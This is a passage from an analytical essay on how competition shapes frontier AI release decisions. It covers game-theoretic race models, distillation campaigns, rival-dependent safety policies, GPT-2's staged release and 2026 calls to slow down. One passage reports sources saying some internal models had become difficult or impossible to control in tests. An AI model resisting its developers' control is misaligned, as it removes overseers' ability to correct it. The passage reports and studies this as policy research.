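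Rivals can also copy abilities through distillation, for which they need only an account on a hosted service, not the weights.

Sales of one model pay for the next. The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that firms may invest less in research if everyone can use the results for free. But he also noted that they might publish anyway, because copying takes time, which gives the originator the market to itself for a while, and because the originator may own something else that becomes more valuable when it publishes. Moonshot was the only seller of Kimi K3 for eleven days before it published the weights. A cloud company can give a model away and earn money from the computers that run it.

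Competition affects leaders and followers differently. A company with the best model has the most to lose when rivals study, use or copy it. A company that trails has fewer secrets worth protecting and needs to attract attention, so publishing weights can help its business. This may partly explain why the leading American companies are less likely to publish weights than their Chinese competitors, whatever either side believes about safety.

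### A race between two teams

The best-known mathematical account of this pressure is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016). It models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

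The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of disaster. A successful winner gets a payoff of 1, and everybody gets 0 in a disaster. When a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity", so a team with enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

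Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The result depends on what the teams know. For example, two teams might have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, with team A's capability at 1.4 and team B's at 1.1.

If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, neither gains by reducing safety, so both take every precaution and there is no risk of disaster. Each has an even chance of winning. If one team cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to about 55 per cent. But its AI would work only 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of winning with a working AI would fall to about 49 per cent.

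If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium safety level is half that capability. Team A, with a capability of 1.4, chooses a safety level of 0.7, and team B, with a capability of 1.1, chooses 0.55. A wins the race by 0.7 to 0.55, with a 30 per cent risk of disaster. A weaker team takes more risk because it needs the extra speed more.

If both teams know both capabilities, B can see that it will lose unless it takes fewer precautions. Losing is worth nothing to B, so it is willing to drop nearly all of them, which would raise its score to about 1.1. A can see this too, so to stay ahead it must keep its own score at 1.1, leaving only 0.3 for safety. A still wins, but the risk of disaster is now 70 per cent.

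Information doesn't always do harm. If A had 1.8 and B had 0.5, B couldn't catch up even without precautions. A would see that it was safe to take every precaution, and the risk would be zero. With private information A would have chosen 0.9, for a risk of 10 per cent. Knowing about a rival is dangerous when the race is close and reassuring when it isn't. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the close races outweigh the others in this example. Applying the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with a maximum capability of 2 throughout, gives these average risks:

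| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In these cases, the number of teams and the enmity between them affect the risk more than information does. With two teams, halving enmity almost halves the risk. Going from two teams to five raises the risk to at least 60 per cent, even if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. The surprising result about information can also reverse when enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a great deal. The race is then safer if every team knows all the capabilities than if each knows only its own.

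### Which assumptions carry the result?

One can apply the model to a product launch by treating capability as how good a product the company could have ready by a given date, and safety as the testing and filters that delay or weaken it. The comparison is helpful but loose, because Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race with one finish and a prize that only one team can win. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models, and the company that launches second still gets customers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models competition between countries, includes an adjustable "winner's advantage" that runs from 0, where coming first brings nothing extra, to 1, where the winner takes everything. An ordinary launch probably belongs near the lower end, while a system that could rapidly improve itself or give its owner a military advantage might belong near the upper end.

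Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck, using a number they call decisiveness to set how reliably the higher score wins. Under their formula, a team whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins about 57 per cent of the time when decisiveness is 1, about 86 per cent when it is 6, and almost always when it is 20. When decisiveness is low, a team gains little by cutting corners, so both teams take more care.

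Emery-Xu and colleagues found that sharing information about capabilities raises risk when decisiveness is high and the rivals are hostile, as in the older model. When decisiveness is lower, sharing reduces risk compared with each side knowing only its own capabilities. In the case they plotted, with enmity of 0.9, the switch came at a decisiveness of 6. Complete ignorance, where neither side knows even its own capabilities, was never more dangerous than private knowledge, but companies that test their own models every week can't choose it.

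It is hard to say how decisive the present competition is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and developers can see clearly how resources turn into progress. AI research fits this description fairly well, since companies have long relied on more computing power to produce better models. But a small lead on benchmarks doesn't reliably win customers, whose choices also depend on price, habit and trust. The race to build the best model may therefore be more decisive than the race to sell it. If so, publishing test results would be riskier in the race to build than in the race to sell.

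In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered a race in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. Both sides then take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions while the benefit depends partly on what the other side does. This version resembles AI releases more closely, since a model from the third-placed company can also help an attacker.

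Teams in these models choose their safety level once, but real companies can react to one another month by month. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes firms that keep pushing a shared frontier forward while the risk of a common disaster grows. When that risk is high compared with profits, each firm would like to stop if its rivals do too. If firms can't clearly see whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, where each carries on, hoping another will give up first. Better information about what rivals are doing helps here, whereas the older model dealt with information about how capable they are.

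Models also differ on how a company that is behind will act. Armstrong and colleagues expect it to threaten the leader by dropping its precautions. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of rival states, found that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), is closer to Armstrong and colleagues' view.

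None of these models can predict the risk of a real launch, because nobody has measured enmity, decisiveness or how much precautions slow development. They are more useful for identifying the conditions under which competition would be dangerous. A developer under pressure could ask how close its nearest rival is, how much it would lose by coming second, and whether its precautions lose it any customers. Careful testing may help sales for companies that sell to banks and hospitals.

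### Does openness help now and hurt later?

In his 2017 paper, Bostrom considered what happens when developers publish code and research instead of keeping them secret. He expected this openness to be mostly good in the short term, because it lets more people use existing techniques at little cost. In the medium term, it might slow research by reducing the profit from it, or speed it up by cutting duplicated work. He couldn't settle which effect was larger, though he thought a single developer that chose to be more open would probably speed up research.

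Bostrom worried most about the long term, when developers come close to building AI far more capable than people. If they all have the same methods, they will be closer together, and the leader can't pause without losing its place. His example is a safety measure that takes six months to design and install after the rest of the system is ready. A company with a year's lead can do that work and stay ahead, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a competitor that skips it. The leader faces the same difficulty if the safe version of a system is much slower than the unsafe one.

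Competition currently leaves developers little room to pause before a release. Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by only four to seven months, and the leading closed developers are often even closer to one another, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of a company's lead.

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good. He thought the same of openness about an organisation's goals and how it is run, because rivals who expect to benefit from each other's success have less reason to rush. Openness about code and science, in his view, was most likely to make the race closer. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also spur rivals on.

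He considered a compromise in which a developer publishes freely at first and stops when the technology becomes dangerous. This would bring the early benefits without the later risks, but it would weaken one of the best arguments for openness. A promise to share the benefits of AI widely isn't credible if the developer can withdraw it once those benefits become large.

Bostrom was writing mainly about sharing code and ideas, and his argument about closer races applies more strongly to published weights than to most of what he had in mind. A rival that downloads weights gets a trained model it can start improving the same day, while a rival that reads a paper still has to buy chips and train its own. The argument applies less to a hosted model, which shows rivals what is possible but gives them no code.

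### Claude, ChatGPT and the winter of 2022

Anthropic said in its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety* that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and it was wary of demonstrating what frontier models could do, even if it didn't publish its methods.

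OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one widely quoted estimate, it had 100 million users within about two months. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google, which had built capable chatbots but kept them from the public, announced its Bard chatbot on 6 February 2023, and Microsoft presented a chatbot for its Bing search engine the next day. Early users published long conversations in which Bing's chatbot produced threats and declarations of love. Microsoft limited the length of conversations within ten days of the launch.

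Anthropic opened Claude to customers in March 2023. It said the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed, so releasing Claude would do less to push the frontier forward. This is marginal-risk reasoning, which compares a release with what is already public, applied to racing between developers instead of misuse.

The episode shows that one company's restraint can delay a race without preventing it. Anthropic's decision may have delayed the race by some months, since an impressive chatbot released in the summer of 2022 could have started it earlier. But the decision also gave OpenAI the advantage of being first, and the public came to know the technology by the name of OpenAI's product.

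There is also evidence that secrecy contributed to the rush. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI staff had heard rumours in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and that this rivalry helped to push ChatGPT out quickly. If so, uncertainty about Anthropic's model helped to start the kind of race that Anthropic had kept the model private to avoid. In the private-information case of the race models, a team likewise has to act on a guess about its rival.

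The two launches that followed are better evidence of competitive pressure than of lasting harm. Microsoft released a chatbot with faults that longer testing would probably have found, but it fixed the worst of them within days. Companies can correct a hosted product after launch, so rushing to release one is much less serious than rushing to release a model's weights.

### What did DeepSeek R1 change?

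In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained to reason through problems step by step. It performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model at a far lower price. Just Security wrote a year later that commentators had widely described the release as a "Sputnik moment" for American leadership in AI. Nvidia, whose chips American AI companies had been buying in huge numbers, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

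Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 and said that his company would bring forward some of its releases. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January and offered it to both free and paying users. Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini would be ready in about two weeks, so the date had hardly moved. R1 may have influenced the terms of access more than the timing. Over the following months OpenAI showed users more of its models' reasoning, and in August it published the gpt-oss weights.

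The comparison between R1 and Sputnik is only partly apt. Sputnik proved to the Americans that a satellite was possible but gave them nothing else. R1 came with its weights and a paper describing the training, so competitors could study the method and build on the result. It also showed that a company with fewer advanced chips could stay close to the leaders, which made every lead look shorter. By Armstrong and colleagues' reasoning, the belief that leads are short would be enough on its own to make companies take more risks.

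### Distillation

American companies soon offered distillation as another explanation for DeepSeek's progress. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of it after R1 appeared, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026), and repeated the charge in a letter to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reported that the letter described continuing efforts to "free-ride" on American research.

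Companies commonly use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. They send a large model many prompts, collect its answers and train a smaller model to give similar ones. A company can do the same with a competitor's model, although the terms of service usually forbid it.

Eleven days after OpenAI's letter, Anthropic published the most detailed account so far, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic doesn't sell in China. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (about 1 per cent of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

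DeepSeek allegedly had Claude write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a completed response and grade answers against a set of criteria. The written reasoning would give another model examples of how to reason, and a developer can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. MiniMax allegedly concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

Anthropic says it linked the accounts to each company with high confidence, using internet addresses, data attached to the requests and information from other companies. In some cases the details matched particular researchers or senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. The effect of the copying is harder to establish than the amount. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial" in Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, but the company couldn't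 say precisely how much the Chinese models had improved.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) made a stronger claim, naming six companies and describing distillation as the core of their development strategy. It accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train both R1 and V3, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China rejected the claims and threatened countermeasures, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

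The published figures don't fully support the word "core". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry overall depends on the practice. The agencies refer to billions of tokens, but developers train large models on trillions, so copied answers can't have replaced ordinary training. They are probably most valuable in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason and use tools. A few million good examples can save a great deal of work at that point. Distillation may explain how the Chinese companies stayed so close to the frontier, but they also needed skill and computing power.

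American developers trained their models on books and websites, often without permission. This weakens the accusers' moral case but doesn't affect the facts. American companies have also reportedly used Chinese models. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post reported that the American company Thinking Machines had used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own model. Moonshot publishes its weights, so this differed from using fraudulent accounts.

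When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new one within 24 hours. General access therefore allows copying to start almost at once, even in countries where the company refuses to sell. Banning accounts has limited effect because resellers replace them. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. Copiers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, which checks on new customers can't prevent.

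A vetted release also keeps a model away from most would-be copiers while access is restricted, as happened during the nine weeks when only approved organisations could use a Mythos-class model.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers' safety policies usually list the dangerous abilities a company will test for and the safeguards it will need before releasing a model that has them. Several also cover what happens if a competitor releases such a model without comparable safeguards.

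In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

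OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other company. Google DeepMind took a broader approach in February 2025, saying that some safeguards benefit society much less if only one company adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. DeepSeek's policy summary also defines risk levels relative to rivals' models.

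Taken on its own, a clause like this is sensible, because strict filters achieve little once people can get the same ability elsewhere. An absolute promise might also be less believable, because investors and staff would expect the company to break it under enough pressure. It may be better to state the exception in advance than to invent one later.

The least careful company can set the standard for the rest. In the two-team example, team B never wins, but its willingness to drop its precautions lowers team A's safety from 1 to 0.3. A rival-dependent clause can have the same effect in stages. One company releases a model with weak safeguards, a second relaxes its rules to match, and a third cites both to justify relaxing its own. This can happen even though each company may be right that its own change adds little risk.

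OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards in one step, and the public announcement lets others object. But OpenAI would also judge whether the rival's safeguards were comparable, and it would benefit from finding that they weren't. An outside body could make that judgement instead. Applying such a clause only after a rival has released a system would also help, because a company can always claim that a competitor is about to do something. Anthropic's 2024 wording allowed it to act before a rival had crossed the threshold.

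These clauses also specify when a company may do less, but they seldom commit it to doing more if others do. A company could use the same logic to raise standards by promising to tighten its safeguards once two or three named competitors had done so. Companies revise their policies often enough to add such a promise.

### Does secrecy make a race worse?

Much of the evidence so far favours limiting what rivals can learn about a company's models. Publishing less gives rivals less to copy and preserves the leading company's chance to pause development. The main counterargument is that rivals who can't see what a company has will overestimate the threat.

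Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States rapidly built more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles, and learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Secrecy had led the Americans to race against a Soviet lead that didn't exist. Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect on the Manhattan Project.

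Secrecy has also worked in some cases. South Africa built nuclear weapons without announcing them, and no rival responded with a programme. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their historical examples to illustrate their model, so the cases can't show how often each outcome occurs. They suggest that silence is safest when rivals suspect nothing. Leading AI companies aren't in that position, because everybody knows they are training better models and many of their employees have friends at competing firms.

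Suppose that two equally capable companies each believe there is a one-in-four chance that the other is far ahead. If falling behind would do serious harm to either company, both may speed up, and each will take the other's hurry as confirmation that it is behind. Accurate information about each other's progress would let both slow down. But if one company had wrongly believed it was well ahead, the same information would push it to speed up.

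General access to a hosted model lets rivals test it and compare it with their own without getting the weights. But they can't test the developer's unreleased model, which is the one they worry about. Independent testers could tell them more about it by examining the developer's best internal model and publishing a broad statement of its abilities. An agreement to slow down would need similar checks, since no company will hold back for long if it can't tell whether the others are.

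The comparison with weapons is also limited because access to a rival's best AI model helps you build your own, through automated research or distillation, while counting another country's missiles doesn't give you any. That is a good reason to share measurements more freely than models, which is close to Bostrom's distinction between openness about capabilities and openness about code. Armstrong and colleagues accepted, despite their result about information, that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

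### Do safety warnings protect incumbents?

The companies that warn most loudly about wide release are often the ones that would lose money from it. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting AI companies form a "safety cartel". He pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend enormous sums while cheaper open-weight models approach the quality of their models, and that little stops their customers from leaving.

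In July 2026 the two companies, normally fierce rivals, were both warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models. A September report from Mozilla put those models just over four months behind the leading closed ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of the two companies' appeals for a slower pace "very suspicious".

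Both critics also think the companies' concerns are real. Von Thun said that many of these views are "very genuinely held", and Loke saw a mixture of safety concerns and commercial anxiety. The two motives are hard to separate because the same measure often serves both. Restricting Mythos Preview kept it from attackers and from anyone who wanted to copy it. Anthropic's report on distillation describes a real weakness in its service, but it also argues for chip export controls, which the company has long supported and which would hold back its competitors.

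Some evidence doesn't fit a purely commercial motive. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, when it faced no competition from cheap Chinese models and a launch might have made it the best-known company in the field. Its warnings about Mythos probably contributed to the export controls of June 2026, which took its own models off the market. But a reputation for building dangerously capable systems can attract customers and investors, so even a warning that loses sales may help a company commercially.

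A company's motive doesn't show whether its warning is correct. Evidence from people who don't sell models is a better guide. AISI's measurements of open-weight models support part of what the companies say. CAISI's assessments do too, although CAISI is an American government body with its own interest in the competition with China. When the only evidence comes from a competitor, as it does for much of the account of distillation, it should carry less weight in a decision to restrict another developer's product.

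Motive matters more when companies propose rules. A rule that bans open weights, or models from a particular country, would remove competitors whether or not their models were dangerous. A rule that requires the same tests and safeguards for every model above a given capability level would cost incumbents money too. Von Thun points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attack, secure them and report serious incidents. Even a neutral rule can favour large companies, because they can more easily afford the tests. A regulator could reduce that advantage by running some of the tests itself and applying the strictest duties only to models that offer capabilities people can't already download.

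## Does one developer's restraint become a norm for others?

Companies notice when a rival holds a model back. The decision sets an example and may give them a procedure they can reuse, such as a way of vetting users. Customers, journalists and employees may start to expect the same restraint from the developer's competitors. Governments may later write the practice into law, since it is easier to require something a company has already shown to be workable.

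OpenAI set out to create a precedent of this kind in 2019, with a language model far weaker than those that worry governments now.

### GPT-2 and its four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model on 14 February, along with the decision to publish only a much smaller version.

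The company worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and automate spam or abuse, so it withheld the weights, training code and dataset. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision, and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many groups did so at first, to give the field time to discuss what developers should publish.

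| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI shared |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample output from all four sizes, and the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model contract for sharing unreleased models, and a report on the findings so far |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

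OpenAI and four outside research groups studied the models between release stages. In a Cornell University study, 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles, though a person had helped select GPT-2's samples. In a later survey, readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million version released in May. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to publish. But the full model's gain over the 355-million version was more than four times as large, so the choice of baseline mattered here too.

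Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. Such text was hard to detect. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9 per cent accuracy. If 100 articles in 10,000 are synthetic, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 95 synthetic articles and 495 written by humans.

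By November OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat.

### Had OpenAI exaggerated the danger?

Many researchers doubted from the start that GPT-2 was as dangerous as OpenAI suggested. Anima Anandkumar, who then directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, said there was no evidence that it could do the harm OpenAI described. Others pointed out that people had lived with Photoshop for decades. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), an essay on the fast.ai website, presented the case for publishing the full model because that case had received little careful thought, but didn't claim to settle the matter. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* answered the Photoshop comparison by arguing that fake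 media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

Withholding the model also had less effect than the schedule suggests. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the staged release, describes two independent replication attempts. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, decided not to publish his version, while Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs in August. Other groups released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its stages anyway, to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

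The critics were probably right about GPT-2 itself, since the feared wave of misuse didn't follow even after the full model and its replicas were public. OpenAI's better argument was that developers should practise on a model where a mistake would do little harm. But when developers practise in public, people who hear a warning about a fairly harmless model may discount the next warning. In 2026, Bruce Schneier described Project Glasswing as a PR move, which shows that this suspicion was still common enough even though the model was much more dangerous.

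### Who followed OpenAI's example?

After OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2, several groups did the same with their own models, at least for a few months. Hugging Face built a conversational system on GPT-2 and withheld the large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the larger versions of Grover, a similar model that wrote news articles. AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and noted that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

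There is good evidence that developers imitate each other's release limits. OpenAI says that the teams behind Grover and at Hugging Face explicitly adopted its approach, and AI21 matched a size that others had already made public. But a limit copied from the leader only works while the leader keeps to it. When OpenAI published a larger version of its model, anyone following the same rule could do so too.

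Some developers still release models in stages, but the public's wait has shrunk from nine months with GPT-2 to nine weeks with Anthropic's Mythos-class models and a planned few days with GPT-6 Astra. Solaiman notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that serious research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company can therefore follow the precedent of staged release while leaving far less time for that research than GPT-2's release did.

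Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues proposed firmer procedures in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, which looked at how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear technology handle dangerous information. They recommended that each AI company set up a review board drawn from its safety and security teams. The board would consider a questionnaire on catastrophic risks before the company published research or shared a model. They also suggested storing findings in private, time-stamped repositories, which could let researchers prove later that they were first and so remove one reason to publish in a hurry.

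Wasil and colleagues were concerned about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one member of a group can act for everyone. Suppose ten developers have the same dangerous model and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 65 per cent. A mistaken decision to withhold is easier to correct, because the developer can still publish later. A norm that developers consult one another first would help with honest mistakes, though it wouldn't stop a company that doesn't care about the danger.

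*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Outside auditors could then report unflattering results without fearing that the developer would drop them from the next release. Neither of the main restricted releases of 2026 used such a board. Anthropic picked the Glasswing partners itself, and the US government approved the first customers for GPT-5.6 Sol.

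### When does it pay to be careful together?

Companies might all prefer a slower and safer release schedule but still rush, because each expects the others to. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield analysed this as a collective action problem in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). All three worked at OpenAI at the time, and Askell and Brundage had helped write its May update on GPT-2.

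Their model is a game between two companies that can each take care or rush. The figures in this example are invented and show what one company expects to gain.

| | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company takes care** | 10 | 0 |
| **Company rushes** | 8 | 4 |

If the company puts the probability that its rival will take care at p, then taking care is worth 10p on average, while rushing is worth 8p + 4(1 − p). Taking care is better when p is above two-thirds.

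Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the example. High trust means a high p. A large shared upside raises the 10, and low exposure raises the 0, so a careful company loses less if its rival rushes. A low advantage from rushing alone reduces the 8, and a large shared downside reduces the 4. If the 0 became 2, the company would need only a 50 per cent chance of its rival cooperating to justify doing the same. But if the 8 became 12, rushing would be the better choice however much the company trusted its rival.

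Verification can create trust. Askell and colleagues recommend opening more of AI development to outside scrutiny in gradual steps each side can match, so that neither has to reveal everything first. They also recommend correcting false beliefs about rivals, working together on shared research problems and rewarding high safety standards.

Self-regulation in other industries suggests that somebody must also be able to punish cheating. Askell and colleagues compare the US nuclear industry's inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemicals industry. People generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose sanctions.

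The conditions for cooperation were mixed in 2026. Anthropic's exposure was fairly low when it withheld Mythos Preview, because it could still sell its Opus models. The shared downside was visible by late June, when the US government had restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. But the leading developers were close together, and Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to gain more from not cooperating. Their model also assumes that each company can see whether the other cooperated, but AI companies can rarely see each other's internal work.

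### Did vetted access spread in 2026?

Anthropic's plan for Mythos Preview resembled the one for GPT-2, with access for selected partners first and the public later. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement with five others and later co-founded Anthropic. They brought the practice with them, so Anthropic's use of it is weak evidence that unconnected companies would adopt it.

OpenAI had probably been working on its programme for vetted security workers before the Glasswing launch. It posted about trusted access a week afterwards, which makes the programme look more like a copy, but a company can hardly design one that quickly. Restricting only Astra's cyber functions also fits a separate response to the same risk better than imitation, since OpenAI might have withheld Astra from the public altogether if it had simply followed Anthropic. Anthropic's example may still have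 made OpenAI's decision easier to defend.

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol in June because the administration had asked it to, so counting Glasswing, Sol and Astra as three examples of a spreading norm would overstate how much the companies influenced each other.

If Chinese developers such as Alibaba, Tencent or Moonshot adopted similar restraint, that would be stronger evidence of a norm, because they answer to a different government and can win customers by offering what American companies withhold. Moonshot instead published the weights of Kimi K3. DeepSeek's short-lived December policy named circumstances in which the company would keep weights private, which is a step towards restraint but not the same as vetting users.

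Documentation has spread more easily than restricted access. When OpenAI published the full GPT-2, it included a model card, a short description of a model's uses and limits, in a format from earlier work by other researchers. Moonshot also published a model card for K3. A system card is a longer report on a model's abilities, the risks its developer found and how the developer tested for them. Anthropic went further than usual by publishing one for Mythos Preview, a model it didn't offer to the public.

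In November, OpenAI published a graph of its training progress that included its next internal model. This differs from publishing a full system card for an unreleased model, because a single score doesn't show how a model behaves or how well its safeguards work. Publishing a full card gives rivals information without bringing in sales, which may limit how many companies copy the practice.

Anthropic's example may have influenced Washington more than it influenced other developers. The June executive order included a voluntary plan for giving infrastructure operators early access, eight weeks after Anthropic had done something similar. Officials were already worried about Mythos by then, so a connection is likely.

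By November, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that recent internal models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Researchers at the two companies talk to each other, but they had also seen similar results in their own laboratories. Company spokespeople said that OpenAI had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases and that Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. They did not say how long a delay lasted or what would end it.

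### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to pace AI development. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Signing didn't commit anyone's employer to slow down, so outsiders had no company promise to check. In September six large technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, but it has no legal force and covers internal controls and outside auditors, not the pace of development.

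Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns in his own essay on 6 September. He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped that slowdowns would become commonplace until the industry had shared safety standards. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that he also wanted governments to coordinate future development. The essay set no date for a slowdown at OpenAI.

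Six days later Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match the commitment.

Altman explicitly matched Anthropic's commitment, so his promise is a clear case of one company following another. It was easy to match because admitting evaluators is much less of a burden on a company than delaying a product. The evaluators could verify later promises, provided they can examine unreleased models and publish their findings without the company's permission. Neither company made a similar commitment to slow down. OpenAI's interest in slowing down can't have been only a reaction to Amodei's,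 because Pachocki's essay came first.

### What would a common limit measure?

Pachocki made a more specific proposal on 22 November. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes his plan for limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. The limits would depend partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

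At each point in the text, a model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-perplexity is the average, over the whole text, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(correct token)**

N is the number of tokens, and a lower score means better predictions. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, its scores can be converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave the correct token.

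| OpenAI's account | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
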